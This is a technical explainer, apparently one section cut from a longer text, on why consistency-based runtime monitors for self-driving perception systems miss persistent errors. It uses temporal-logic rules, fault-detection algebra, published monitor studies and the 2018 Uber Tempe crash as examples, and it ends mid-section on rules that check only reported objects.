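# Consistent perception errors that runtime monitors cannot detect

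## What perception monitors check when the truth is not available

A self-driving car or mobile robot uses software called a perception system to compute a description of its surroundings at each moment from sensor data. This description, the perception output, is chiefly a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class such as "car" or "pedestrian". The vehicle steers and brakes based on this list, so a mistake in it can cause a collision. Many vehicles therefore also have a runtime monitor, which checks the perception output while the vehicle is moving and raises an alarm when the output appears faulty.

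Consistency-based monitors, a common design, raise an alarm when perception outputs contradict each other over time or across sensors or models, or when they violate known physical limits. Developers may cite such a monitor in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The weak point of that argument is consistent errors, where the monitored outputs are wrong but pass every check the monitor makes. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a lamp post in every frame, at a plausible size and in a plausible place, the monitor has no contradiction to detect.

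### From sensor data to tracks

Uber's 2018 test cars are a useful example of a perception system because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed description of it after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The lidar measured distances in every direction, out to more than 100 metres, by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures distance in the same way with radio waves, and Uber's had a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65. The cameras supplied images for finding and classifying obstacles, and the forward camera was also used to read signs and traffic lights.

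Turning sensor data into a list of objects takes several steps. A detector, today usually a neural network, processes one frame at a time (such as a camera image or one sweep of the lidar) and returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors often return several boxes for one object, so a clean-up step removes overlapping boxes with lower scores. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) used a tracker called SORT, which gives each object an identification number and follows it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. A track is the record of one object across successive frames. A system with several sensors also merges their results into one list, a step called fusion. Uber's system did this with a priority scheme that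 favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones.

In ordinary software, a runtime monitor can often read the quantity it has to check. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that perception is different. A detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or give an object the wrong class or size, and recognising any of these errors directly would require knowing what is really on the road. People label test recordings by hand, but a moving car has no such labels, and if it had another reliable source of them it would not need the detector.

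When the truth is not available, perception monitors rely on indirect evidence, which Cheng and colleagues sort into four types: redundancy (comparing the sensors), domain knowledge (applying Newton's laws), temporal consistency (comparing the frames), and the network's internal activity (looking for patterns that never occurred in training). A consistency-based monitor uses the first three.

The confidence score is a poor substitute for the truth, because a model can be wrong with a high score. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the basic problems of neural networks. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks labelled about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

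### Rules about what may change between frames

The most formal way to write a consistency check is in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Engineers have long used one version, Signal Temporal Logic, for control systems, where the monitor follows a fixed set of signals such as speed or pressure. Perception output has no such fixed set, because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which dates from 2018, handles this with rules that can cover all the objects in a frame, refer to their classes and scores, and "freeze" a frame to compare it with later ones. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare two detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and argued that such rules give useful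 information about quality even without labels.

A natural first rule is that an object must not change class. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, allow the system one second to settle on a class and forbid changes after that until the object disappears. Without the one-second allowance, the rule in symbols is:

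□ ∀id@x. □ ∀id′. ( id′ = id ⇒ C(id′) = C(id) )

The square means "in this frame and every later one". ∀id@x picks each object reported in a frame and freezes the frame as x, so C(id) stands for the class the object had in that frame. The rest of the formula requires any later object with the same identification number to have the same class. The following example uses invented data at ten frames a second, in which track 7 is really a cyclist and track 8 a person pushing a wide cart.

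| Frame | Time (s) | Class of track 7 | Class of track 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | cyclist | car |
| 2 | 0.1 | cyclist | car |
| 3 | 0.2 | pedestrian | car |
| 4 | 0.3 | cyclist | car |
| 5 | 0.4 | cyclist | car |

For track 7, the class frozen in frame 1 is "cyclist". Frame 2 has the same class, but in frame 3 the track number still matches while the class is "pedestrian", so the implication fails and the whole rule is false. A monitor running live could raise the alarm at frame 3, a fifth of a second after the object first appeared. For track 8, every comparison is between "car" and "car", whichever frame is the starting point, so the rule holds. The monitor therefore flags the track that was right in four frames out of five and passes the one that was wrong in all five, because the formula compares a track's label only with its earlier labels, not with what the object is. The monitor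 would also have missed another person standing in the road if no frame had listed them, because ∀ ranges only over reported objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state the assumption that the detector always detects objects.

Real data looks much like track 7. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the SqueezeDet detector on six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and object 2 was labeled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist. The rule correctly fails on this sequence. In the fifth frame, however, box 2 lies almost exactly where box 3 was one frame earlier, so at least that change of label seems to come from a mix-up of numbers rather than from the classifier. An alarm from this kind of rule shows that something went wrong in the detector, classifier or tracker, but not in which one.

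The strictness of the rule is also a choice. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if a ban on all changes is too severe, one could require the right class in at least four frames out of five. A monitor has no access to the right class, so in practice it would have to check for the same class in four frames out of five. Track 7 in the invented example raises no alarm under that rule either. Every such relaxation reduces nuisance alarms but lets some more errors through.

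TQTL cannot express spatial requirements, such as that an object must not jump across the image between two frames, or that a three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. Two closely related extensions can express them, Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic and the Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic of Hekmatnejad and colleagues. Hekmatnejad and colleagues analyse recordings after the event. The PerceMon tool evaluates rules in Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic while the system runs, using a buffer that holds as many recent frames as the rule needs.

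Its developers gave it two rules. The first applies to any object that the detector reports with a score above 0.8 and that is not near the edge of the image. That object must also have been detected in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Objects near the edges are exempt because they may be entering or leaving the picture. The second rule requires an object's box to overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. Both rules are sensible, but the wording of each leaves gaps. A child who steps out from behind a parked van would break the first rule, even though the child really does appear in mid-image. A detection that drops out in mid-image and never returns would not break it, because the rule applies only to objects detected in the current frame.

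Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in the CARLA driving simulator on two scenes, a cyclist crossing a badly lit road and a half-hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses. They measured computing time, which was about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and 500 to 600 microseconds with ten. This is fast enough for a car to run such checks, at least for simple rules, but computing time grows exponentially with the number of objects a single rule has to compare. The measurements don't show what share of detector errors the two rules catch.

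Newer work applies the rules to different inputs. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, regard converting sensor data into statements like "object 7 is a cyclist" as brittle, so they write temporal rules over a network's internal representations instead. Their work so far covers robot arms handling objects. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes monitors that estimate safety-relevant quantities from images and attach a statistical guarantee to the estimate, and it reports a check on real driving data from Waymo. Such a guarantee depends on the road resembling the calibration data.

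### Limits on motion, and agreement between sensors

Physics supplies another set of rules. If p is an object's position, v its speed and Δt the time between frames, a monitor can require

|p(t) − p(t − Δt)| ≤ v_max · Δt and |v(t) − v(t − Δt)| ≤ a_max · Δt

where v_max and a_max are the highest speed and acceleration thought possible for that class of object. Suppose, with invented numbers, a limit of 4 metres per second for pedestrians and ten frames a second. A pedestrian track that moves 1.5 metres between frames implies 15 metres per second and sets off an alarm. A track whose speed goes from 1 to 3 metres per second in one frame stays under the speed limit but implies an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of a falling stone, and the second inequality catches it.

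These rules are hard to set tightly. If measurement noise shifts the estimated position of a standing person by 0.3 metres from one frame to the next, the person appears to move at 3 metres per second, so designers have to smooth the track or loosen the limit. The limits also depend on the class. A pedestrian whom the detector has labelled as a car is checked against the limits for cars, which no pedestrian will exceed.

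Model assertions are a less formal approach with the most useful quantitative results. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) is based on the observation that developers often know from experience how their models go wrong. A model assertion is a short piece of code that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the suspected error is, or zero if it flags nothing. Four of the paper's assertions concern objects on roads.

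Two of these, flicker and appear, allow an object at most one transition into or out of view within a period of T seconds, which the developer picks. A car may come into view, but it is a violation if the car then vanishes and comes back within T seconds. The assertion multibox fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, since three vehicles cannot occupy the same place. The assertion agree projects the three-dimensional boxes from the lidar onto the camera image and checks them against the camera's boxes.

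When agree fires, at least one of the two sensors must be wrong, which makes it a strong check. But a sensor can also be wrong without agree firing. The sample code that Kang and colleagues print for such a comparison counts the lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps, so it misses an object that only the camera reports. A developer could fix this by running the comparison in both directions, but the check would still miss an object that neither sensor reports.

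### Precision describes the alarms, not the silence

Kang and colleagues drew 50 cases at random from those that had triggered each assertion and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong. It was wrong in all 50 cases for multibox, 98 per cent for agree, 96 per cent for flicker and 88 per cent for appear. Assertions for two different tasks, involving faces in television news and heart rhythms, reached 100 per cent. Flicker and appear also reach 100 per cent if mistakes in numbering objects count as errors. The KITTI frames show the same confusion between tracker and detector. None of the assertions needed more than 60 lines of code.

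This is good evidence that an alarm from such an assertion deserves attention. The samples are small, though (50 correct out of 50 is still compatible with a true figure of about 94 per cent), and the results for flicker and appear come from video of street traffic because the driving data had too few frames a second (two) for those checks. Kang and colleagues also examined the ten highest-confidence errors that each video assertion found. Some were in the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes, so consistency checks can catch errors that a monitor based only on low confidence scores would miss.

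The figure of 88 to 100 per cent is a precision, but readers of a safety argument can easily mistake it for recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that set off an alarm. Suppose a perception system makes 1,000 errors and its monitor raises 50 alarms, 49 of them correct. The monitor's precision is 98 per cent, as high as that of agree, but its recall is only 4.9 per cent because it misses 951 errors. A second monitor that catches 980 of the errors and raises 20 false alarms also has a precision of 98 per cent, but its recall is 98 per cent too, so precision alone cannot distinguish the two monitors.

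Kang and colleagues sampled from the alarms, so their sample could not include errors that raised no alarm. Measuring recall requires searching the recordings for errors independently of the monitor, then counting how many of them it caught. A safety case needs a slightly stricter measure, monitor coverage, which is the share of a stated class of errors for which the monitor raises an alarm in time. The timing matters because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a car keeps moving between the start of an error and its detection, and after a certain delay even full braking no longer prevents the collision.

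### The Tempe crash

Kang et al. and Hekmatnejad et al. both cite the Tempe crash as a reason for their work. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber car under computer control approached at about 44 miles per hour. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her.

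| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other in alternation | left lane and stationary in alternation |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
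| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The changes of class did harm because the software that predicted an object's path was designed to discard the object's tracking history whenever the class changed. The system treated an object of class "other" as stationary, and it had to build up a new history for a newly labelled vehicle or bicycle before it could use the object's movement. It therefore kept restarting its prediction for a pedestrian who was walking steadily into the car's path. By the time the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. It then delayed any response for one second, a precaution that Uber had added against false alarms. The car struck her at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB found the probable cause to be that the human operator, who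 had been looking at her phone, failed to watch the road. It linked several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

No sensor failed that night, and the system reported no fault, but a rule against changes of class would have been broken repeatedly. If "other" counts as a class, the lidar labels first broke the rule 4.2 seconds before impact, when "other" became "vehicle". If "other" means "not yet classified", the first violation came within about half a second after that. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, stopping from the car's speed at that point, within the system's own braking limits, takes about 42 metres. An alarm then would have come in time if something in the car had acted on it, but that is a big assumption because the system's designers already worried about unnecessary braking. According to NTSB's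 *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later took a different approach and changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its class changes.

The table also shows how narrowly the rule would have succeeded. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so her label was wrong for the whole encounter. This makes it a persistent error, one that lasts for as long as it matters to safety. The rule could have detected it only because the wrong labels differed. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, whenever a label stayed the same from one reading to the next, the system predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, clear of the car. It did not predict a path fully in the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the label was "bicycle" again. If the label had stayed at "vehicle" throughout, a rule against changes of class would not have been violated.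 A longer history might have corrected the predicted path, but the NTSB's data don't show whether it would have.

Four kinds of error pass consistency checks. In a persistent miss, the perception system never reports an object while it matters to safety, so the rules have nothing to apply to. In a stable wrong label, an object keeps the same false class, or another false attribute such as its direction of travel, from the first frame to the last. In a shared error, two or more sensors, models or vehicles meant to check each other make the same mistake at the same time, so comparing them shows no disagreement. With a physical adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in the scene to mislead the network, an attacker can deliberately cause a steady miss or false label. Ferreira and colleagues consider such patches likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

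## Working out which errors a given monitor cannot see

Persistent misses, stable wrong labels, shared errors and adversarial patches are broad categories, and a particular monitor may catch some of the errors in each. An assessor who knows what data a monitor reads and what rules it applies can work out much of what it will miss without a test drive. To do this, the assessor compares the scene in which an error occurs with another scene in which the same perception output would be right.

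### Two scenes, one set of data

Suppose the pedestrian whom the perception system reports as a lamp post in every frame is standing still at the kerb. On another street, a real lamp post stands at the same distance from the car, and the system reports it correctly. A monitor that reads only the list of reported objects receives the same entry on both streets, a lamp post with the same position and size and a speed of zero.

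A monitor is a function that takes in data d, including any earlier frames it stores, and returns m(d), which is either an alarm or no alarm. Since d is the same on both streets, m(d) is the same too. The monitor either stays silent on both and misses the pedestrian, or raises an alarm on both and is wrong about the lamp post. Stricter thresholds, better rules or more training would not separate the two streets, because they change m but not d. Randomness doesn't help either, because a monitor that raises an alarm on 1 per cent of such entries will do so for 1 per cent of the pedestrians and 1 per cent of the lamp posts.

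A car that braked for every false alarm would be unusable. Suppose a fleet of cars reports a million stationary lamp posts, ten of which are really pedestrians. An alarm on every report would catch all ten errors but also produce 999,990 false alarms.

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves a version of this result for computer-controlled systems such as power grids and water networks. An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation. In one simulated example, an attacker steals water from a reservoir and alters the measurements so that they still fit normal operation. The paper assumes a linear system and an attacker who knows everything about it, but the step from identical measurements to undetectability requires only that the monitor give the same answer to the same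 data. It therefore also applies to accidental errors.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes each check as a test with a scope, meaning the set of failures that the test covers. For example, a test that compares lidar and camera detections covers a miss by either detector, but it can still pass when both miss. The results of all the tests form a "syndrome". If two different sets of failures can produce the same syndrome, the syndrome cannot show which of them occurred. If one of those sets is empty, a faulty system can pass every test just as a healthy one would, and the monitor does not detect the fault.

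Antonante and colleagues also derive guarantees that hold up to a stated number of simultaneous failures. That number matters in a safety case. If at most one detector can fail at a time, a pass from the camera-lidar comparison shows that both are right, but only because the assumption excludes shared errors. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) treats the limitation more explicitly, by building into the monitor a relation that specifies which events it cannot tell apart.

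The second scene must be one the vehicle could plausibly meet, and it must match all of the monitor's inputs. If the pedestrian at the kerb starts to walk and the label stays "lamp post", the list contains a lamp post moving at 1.4 metres per second. Lamp posts don't move, so a rule against moving ones would catch the error without raising false alarms on correct data. The same wrong label can therefore be undetectable while a person waits to cross and become detectable once they step off the kerb, which may be too late.

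### Where the argument stops

The argument holds strictly only when the data match exactly. Often, a scene that the system perceives correctly could produce the same data but rarely would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system reports a height under 2 metres for 95 per cent of the pedestrians it mistakes for lamp posts and for 0.1 per cent of real lamp posts. A rule against short lamp posts would then catch most of these errors with few false alarms, even though short lamp posts exist. An assessor would therefore be wrong to call the error undetectable just because a correctly perceived scene could produce the same data.

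Judging such cases requires knowing how often each kind of data occurs with and without the error. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of a test's results under a suspected fault with the distribution from a healthy system. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the divergence is above zero, repeated readings can in principle build up evidence of the fault. In practice, successive frames are far from independent. Twenty height estimates of one person in one coat may all contain the same mistake, and a calculation that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the evidence.

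Which errors a monitor can detect also depends on the data it reads. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish a static monitor, which examines each moment separately, from a dynamic monitor, which also uses the relations between measurements at different times. In their model, a static monitor cannot detect any attack that changes only the physical state of the system, such as stealing water without tampering with the sensors. A dynamic monitor can detect some of these attacks. For perception, Antonante and colleagues proved that combining tests from several moments never lowers the number of failures the tests can identify. It may not raise the number either, and in their experiments with a simulated car the gain was slight. A persistent error can pass every test at every moment, in which case combining the results adds no information.

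Other changes to the data, such as another sensor or a different viewpoint, can let the monitor distinguish scenes that previously looked alike. The list of undetectable errors therefore applies only to one monitor with one set of inputs, and it goes out of date when those inputs change.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

For numerical quantities such as distance, fault-detection theory describes the undetectable errors exactly. Let x be the true quantities, z the measurements, and H a matrix that describes how the measurements depend on the truth. Without noise or errors, z = Hx. The monitor does not have x, so it computes the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best and checks how much of them the estimate leaves unexplained. This remainder, the residual, is

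r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH†)z

where I is the identity matrix and H† is the pseudo-inverse of H, which gives the least-squares estimate x̂ = H†z. A residual of zero means that the measurements agree with each other. Now add an error of the form Hc, where c is any change in the true quantities:

z = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

Error-free sensors would give these same measurements if the truth were x + c. The residual is zero, as it would be without the error, and the estimate is wrong by c (provided the measurements are sufficient to determine x). Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved the converse, that in the noise-free model a static monitor misses only errors of this form.

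In the simplest case, a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to one pedestrian. H is then a column of two ones, and the residual is zero when the two distances are equal. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Camera (m) | Lidar (m) | Estimate (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Camera reads 1 m too far | 21 | 20 | 20.5 | 1 |
| Both read 1 m too far | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

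When only the camera is wrong, the estimate is off by half a metre and the monitor can detect the error from the difference. When both are wrong by the same amount, the difference is zero, so the monitor cannot detect the error even though the estimate is off by a full metre, the largest error in the table. In matrix terms, the shared error is Hc with c = 1.

Two sensors are unlikely to be wrong by exactly the same amount if their errors are unrelated, but errors with a common cause can match. Suppose both sensors sit on the same roof rack, and the software uses a figure for the distance from rack to front bumper that is 1 metre too small. Every distance measured from the bumper then comes out 1 metre too large. The algebra shows which errors would be undetectable, but not how often they happen.

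A third sensor mounted elsewhere, with its own correct calibration, would read 20 metres, and the disagreement would set off an alarm. A majority vote would then reject the third sensor, the only correct one. In general, according to Pasqualetti and colleagues, the number of measurements affected by the smallest undetectable error is the smallest number of non-zero entries Hc can have when Hc is not zero. That number is two for two sensors measuring one distance, and three for three sensors. Adding sensors raises the number that must err together, but an error common to all of them is always possible.

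In a linear system, a better residual cannot always make a fault detectable. *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997) presents a method that can produce every linear residual that is unaffected by disturbances and stays at zero while the system is healthy. Whether a fault can show up in any of these residuals depends on the system and its sensors. If it shows up in none, a new formula using the same measurements will not detect it.

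Real measurements contain noise, so a healthy system's residual is never exactly zero. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022), which concerns faults at an X-ray laser facility, uses a likelihood measure to decide when the deviation is significant. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) assumes a known upper limit on the noise and a limit on the number of sensors in error. An error of the form Hc still drops out completely, whatever its size, but noise also allows small errors of other forms to pass. If the alarm threshold in the example is half a metre, a camera that reads 0.4 metres too far would pass on its own.

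### Why a constant offset passes a motion check

The same reasoning applies to a single sensor followed over time. Suppose the perception system reports an object's position as p(t) + b, where p(t) is the true position and b is a constant offset. A motion check uses the change between frames:

[p(t) + b] − [p(t − Δt) + b] = p(t) − p(t − Δt)

The offset b cancels, and it also cancels in speeds and accelerations computed from the positions. The same positions would be correct if the object really were b further away and moved in the same way.

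The table shows invented positions, at ten frames a second, for a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1 metre per second. The monitor raises an alarm if the implied speed exceeds 4 metres per second.

| Distance reported (m) | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Highest implied speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 1 |
| 1 m too far throughout | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 1 |
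| 1 m too far in frame 3 only | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 11 |
| 1 m too far from frame 3 onwards | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 9 |

An offset in frame 3 alone produces two impossible jumps, one out and one back. An offset that starts in frame 3 and stays produces one jump, after which the track looks normal again. An offset present from the first frame produces none. In Nyberg's terms, a fault is strongly detectable if it leaves a lasting mark on the residual when it is constant. A constant offset is only weakly detectable by a motion check, because it appears in the residual only when it begins. If the monitor clears its alarm after a few frames that pass the check, the car may go on using a position that is still wrong.

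A slowly growing offset can also pass the monitor. If the error in the example starts at zero and grows by 0.1 metres per frame, the system reports 20.0 metres in every frame and the walking pedestrian appears to stand still. After two seconds the reported position is wrong by 2 metres. In matrix form, the monitor stacks the positions from successive frames into one list and multiplies it by a matrix P chosen so that PO = 0, where O maps the initial state to the whole sequence of positions. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) gives this as the classical parity space method. For an object moving at constant speed, a suitable P for three frames is the row (1, −2, 1). A constant offset b gives b − 2b + b = 0, and an offset that grows steadily through 0, g and 2g gives 0 − 2g + 2g = 0. An offset b in the middle frame alone gives −2b, which is not zero.

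### Buerkle and colleagues' measurements

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel Labs measured the effect in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021). They designed a monitor light enough to run on a processor that could meet car-safety standards. It combines motion checks with a separate check against lidar data. They wanted it to catch position errors of about 1 metre, enough to put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of about 3 metres per second, roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one.

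The motion check estimates an object's acceleration and turn rate from consecutive readings of its speed and heading, then predicts its next position. It raises an alarm if the acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared in either direction, if the object turns faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or if the reported position differs from the prediction by more than the margins of error.

The lidar check divides a 100-by-100-metre area around the car into square cells and uses the lidar points to estimate the probability that something occupies each cell. It excludes points from the ground and from structures that the car can pass under. The check then compares the grid with the object list. A reported object whose area contains no occupied cell is probably a ghost, and an occupied cell outside every reported object suggests a missed or misplaced object.

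The main tests used the CARLA simulator, with one scenario in a residential area where pedestrians crossed at random and another at an urban intersection with pedestrians and vehicles. Each scenario contained more than 1,000 relevant object states, where a state is one object at one moment. Instead of a perception system's output, the monitor received the simulator's own list of true objects with errors added. Because every added error was known, the tests could measure recall, which Kang and colleagues could not do by sampling alarms.

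| Added error | Motion checks | Lidar check |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent position offset, away from the car | Not detected | Recall above 90% from 0.4 m (0.2 m cells) or 0.7 m (0.5 m cells) |
| Transient position offset | Recall above 95% over 0.4 m when errors were infrequent | Similar to permanent offsets, but about 90% at the intersection |
| Permanent speed error | Reliable above 6 m/s | Not detected |
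| Transient speed error | Effective above 2 m/s | Not detected |

The motion checks could not detect permanent position offsets, as expected from the algebra, but the lidar check could, because the lidar points stayed at the object's true position while the reported box moved away from them. The smallest offset the lidar check can detect depends on the cell size. Buerkle and colleagues derived a worst-case limit of √2 times the sum of the cell size and a safety margin of 0.1 metres, plus an allowance for measurement uncertainty. Without that allowance, the limit is about 0.42 metres for the small cells and 0.85 metres for the large ones. The measured thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 metres are somewhat below these limits.

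A repeat of the permanent-offset test on nuScenes, a public set of real driving recordings, used only the lidar check because the data lacked true speeds. The results were comparable, with recall levelling off at around 90 per cent for larger offsets. Most of the missed errors were due to objects hidden from the lidar, as at the simulated intersection. False alarms were rare in the simulated pedestrian scenario. The lidar check produced none until the position noise reached about 0.3 metres, and the rate for the motion checks stayed below 0.5 per cent.

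For transient offsets, the recall of the motion checks fell as Buerkle and colleagues added errors to a larger share of the frames. To see why, suppose an error of the same size and direction affects each frame independently with probability q. A motion check can then notice a wrong frame only if the frame before or after it is right, which has probability 1 − q². This probability is 99 per cent at q = 0.1, 36 per cent at q = 0.8, and zero at q = 1, when the offset is permanent.

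Speed errors behave differently because the list contains both speed and position, and Buerkle and colleagues altered only the speed. A transient error makes the speed jump, which implies an impossible acceleration. With frames 0.1 seconds apart and an uncertainty of 1 metre per second in each speed reading, their formula puts the smallest detectable jump at 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1, or about 2.1 metres per second. A permanent error causes no jump, but it makes the predicted position overshoot or undershoot the reported one. For an error of 3 metres per second, the discrepancy is only 0.15 to 0.3 metres per frame at the simulator's update rate, which is hard to tell from measurement error. The detection threshold for permanent speed errors is therefore 6 metres per second, twice what they needed. They acknowledge that their results are sufficient except for these errors.

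A permanent position offset leaves no contradiction in the object list, so no rule applied to that list could find it. With a constant speed error, the reported speed disagrees with the change in position, and the disagreement grows over a longer interval. An error of 3 metres per second amounts to 1.5 metres over half a second. In the paper's analysis, longer intervals usually help. However, many trackers estimate speed from successive positions. If the positions drift to match the wrong speed, the disagreement disappears, and a longer interval will not reveal the error.

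The experiment's design limits how far a safety case can rely on its results. The permanent offsets all moved objects away from the car, although the 1-metre target was justified partly by sideways errors, such as placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Offsets towards the car are harder for the lidar check to find, because the reported box may still cover the lidar points. Buerkle and colleagues argue that these offsets are typically not safety-critical because they make the car more cautious, but unnecessary braking has its own risks. More importantly, the added errors were unrelated to the lidar. If a car's perception system also uses that lidar, a sensor fault could shift the object list and the grid together, and the comparison could miss the error, as with the two sensors on one roof rack.

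### A procedure for listing a monitor's blind spots

An assessor can use a table to apply the argument to a particular monitor. The first step is to record exactly what the monitor reads. A car may have a lidar and eight cameras while its monitor receives only the merged object list. The record should include the list's fields, the frame rate and the number of past frames the monitor stores, because a monitor with a half-second buffer cannot compare positions two seconds apart.

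The assessor then examines the monitor's rules, including their thresholds and exemptions. A rule may ignore objects near the edge of the image, or allow a second for an object's class to settle, and these gaps are not apparent from its name. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) makes the general point that each test can detect only some failures. The assessor therefore has to consider all the rules together.

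The list of hazardous errors should come from a hazard analysis rather than the monitor's documentation, which tends to list the errors its designers had in mind. Antonante and colleagues suggest established methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each component could fail and with what consequences. The detector errors that Cheng and colleagues list are a reasonable start, and Buerkle and colleagues add errors of position and speed. Each entry also needs a duration, because assigning the wrong class for one frame and assigning it for the whole encounter can have opposite results.

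For each error, the assessor then looks for a scene that, if perceived correctly, would give the monitor the same data. In the following example, the numbers are invented. The monitor reads a merged object list ten times a second and stores one second of data. It raises an alarm if a track changes class, if a track vanishes and returns within a second, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle exceeds the speed limit for its class. It also raises an alarm if an object's position after one frame is more than 0.4 metres from the position its reported speed implies.

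| Hazardous error | Correct scene with the same data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian never reported | The same street without the pedestrian | Undetectable from this data |
| Standing pedestrian reported as a lamp post throughout | A lamp post in that place | Undetectable from this data |
| Walking pedestrian reported as a lamp post throughout | None, as lamp posts do not move | Detectable, but no rule covers it |
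| Pedestrian reported 1 m too far away throughout | A pedestrian 1 m further away | Undetectable from this data |
| Cyclist riding at 3 m/s reported with speed zero but correct positions | None, as a stationary cyclist's position would not change | Detectable, but 0.3 m per frame is within the tolerance |
| Pedestrian's class alternates with "bicycle" | None, as a pedestrian does not turn into a bicycle | The class rule raises an alarm |

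The middle column separates two kinds of blind spot. Where a matching correct scene exists, only different data can help, but where none exists and the monitor still raises no alarm, the developer can repair the rules. A speed limit of zero for lamp posts would catch the error involving the walking pedestrian, and checking the cyclist's position over the full second that the monitor already stores would increase the discrepancy from 0.3 to 3 metres.

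Some cases will fall between "undetectable" and "detectable" because a matching scene exists but is rare. The assessor should then record how rare it is, and on what evidence, rather than force the case into either category. The last row also needs further work, because the alarm is only predicted. A test with added errors can check whether the alarm occurs and whether it comes early enough for the car to respond.

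The assessor has to imagine the matching scenes and can miss some, so "none" means only that nobody has found one yet. A scene that someone has found is firm evidence of a blind spot. A second person who did not design the monitor can help by trying to fill in the empty cells. The table also has to be updated when the software changes. If a tracker update begins to calculate speed from position, a cyclist whose reported position fails to move will also have a reported speed of zero. That output would be correct for a stopped cyclist, so the repaired rule no longer catches the error.

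## Checking for objects missed in every frame

A monitor that reads only the object list cannot detect a persistent miss, because the list would be the same if the missed object were absent. An assessor can still find out how often persistent misses happen. Ordinary test results are a poor guide to this, because they usually count frames rather than objects and the tracker may fill in missing detections before anyone counts them.

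### Rules with nothing to check

Most consistency rules have the form "every reported object must...". In symbols:

∀o ( reported(o) ⇒ φ(o) )

Here φ stands for whatever the rule demands, such as keeping the same class. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the only thing that can break the rule is an object for which

reported(o) ∧ ¬φ(o)

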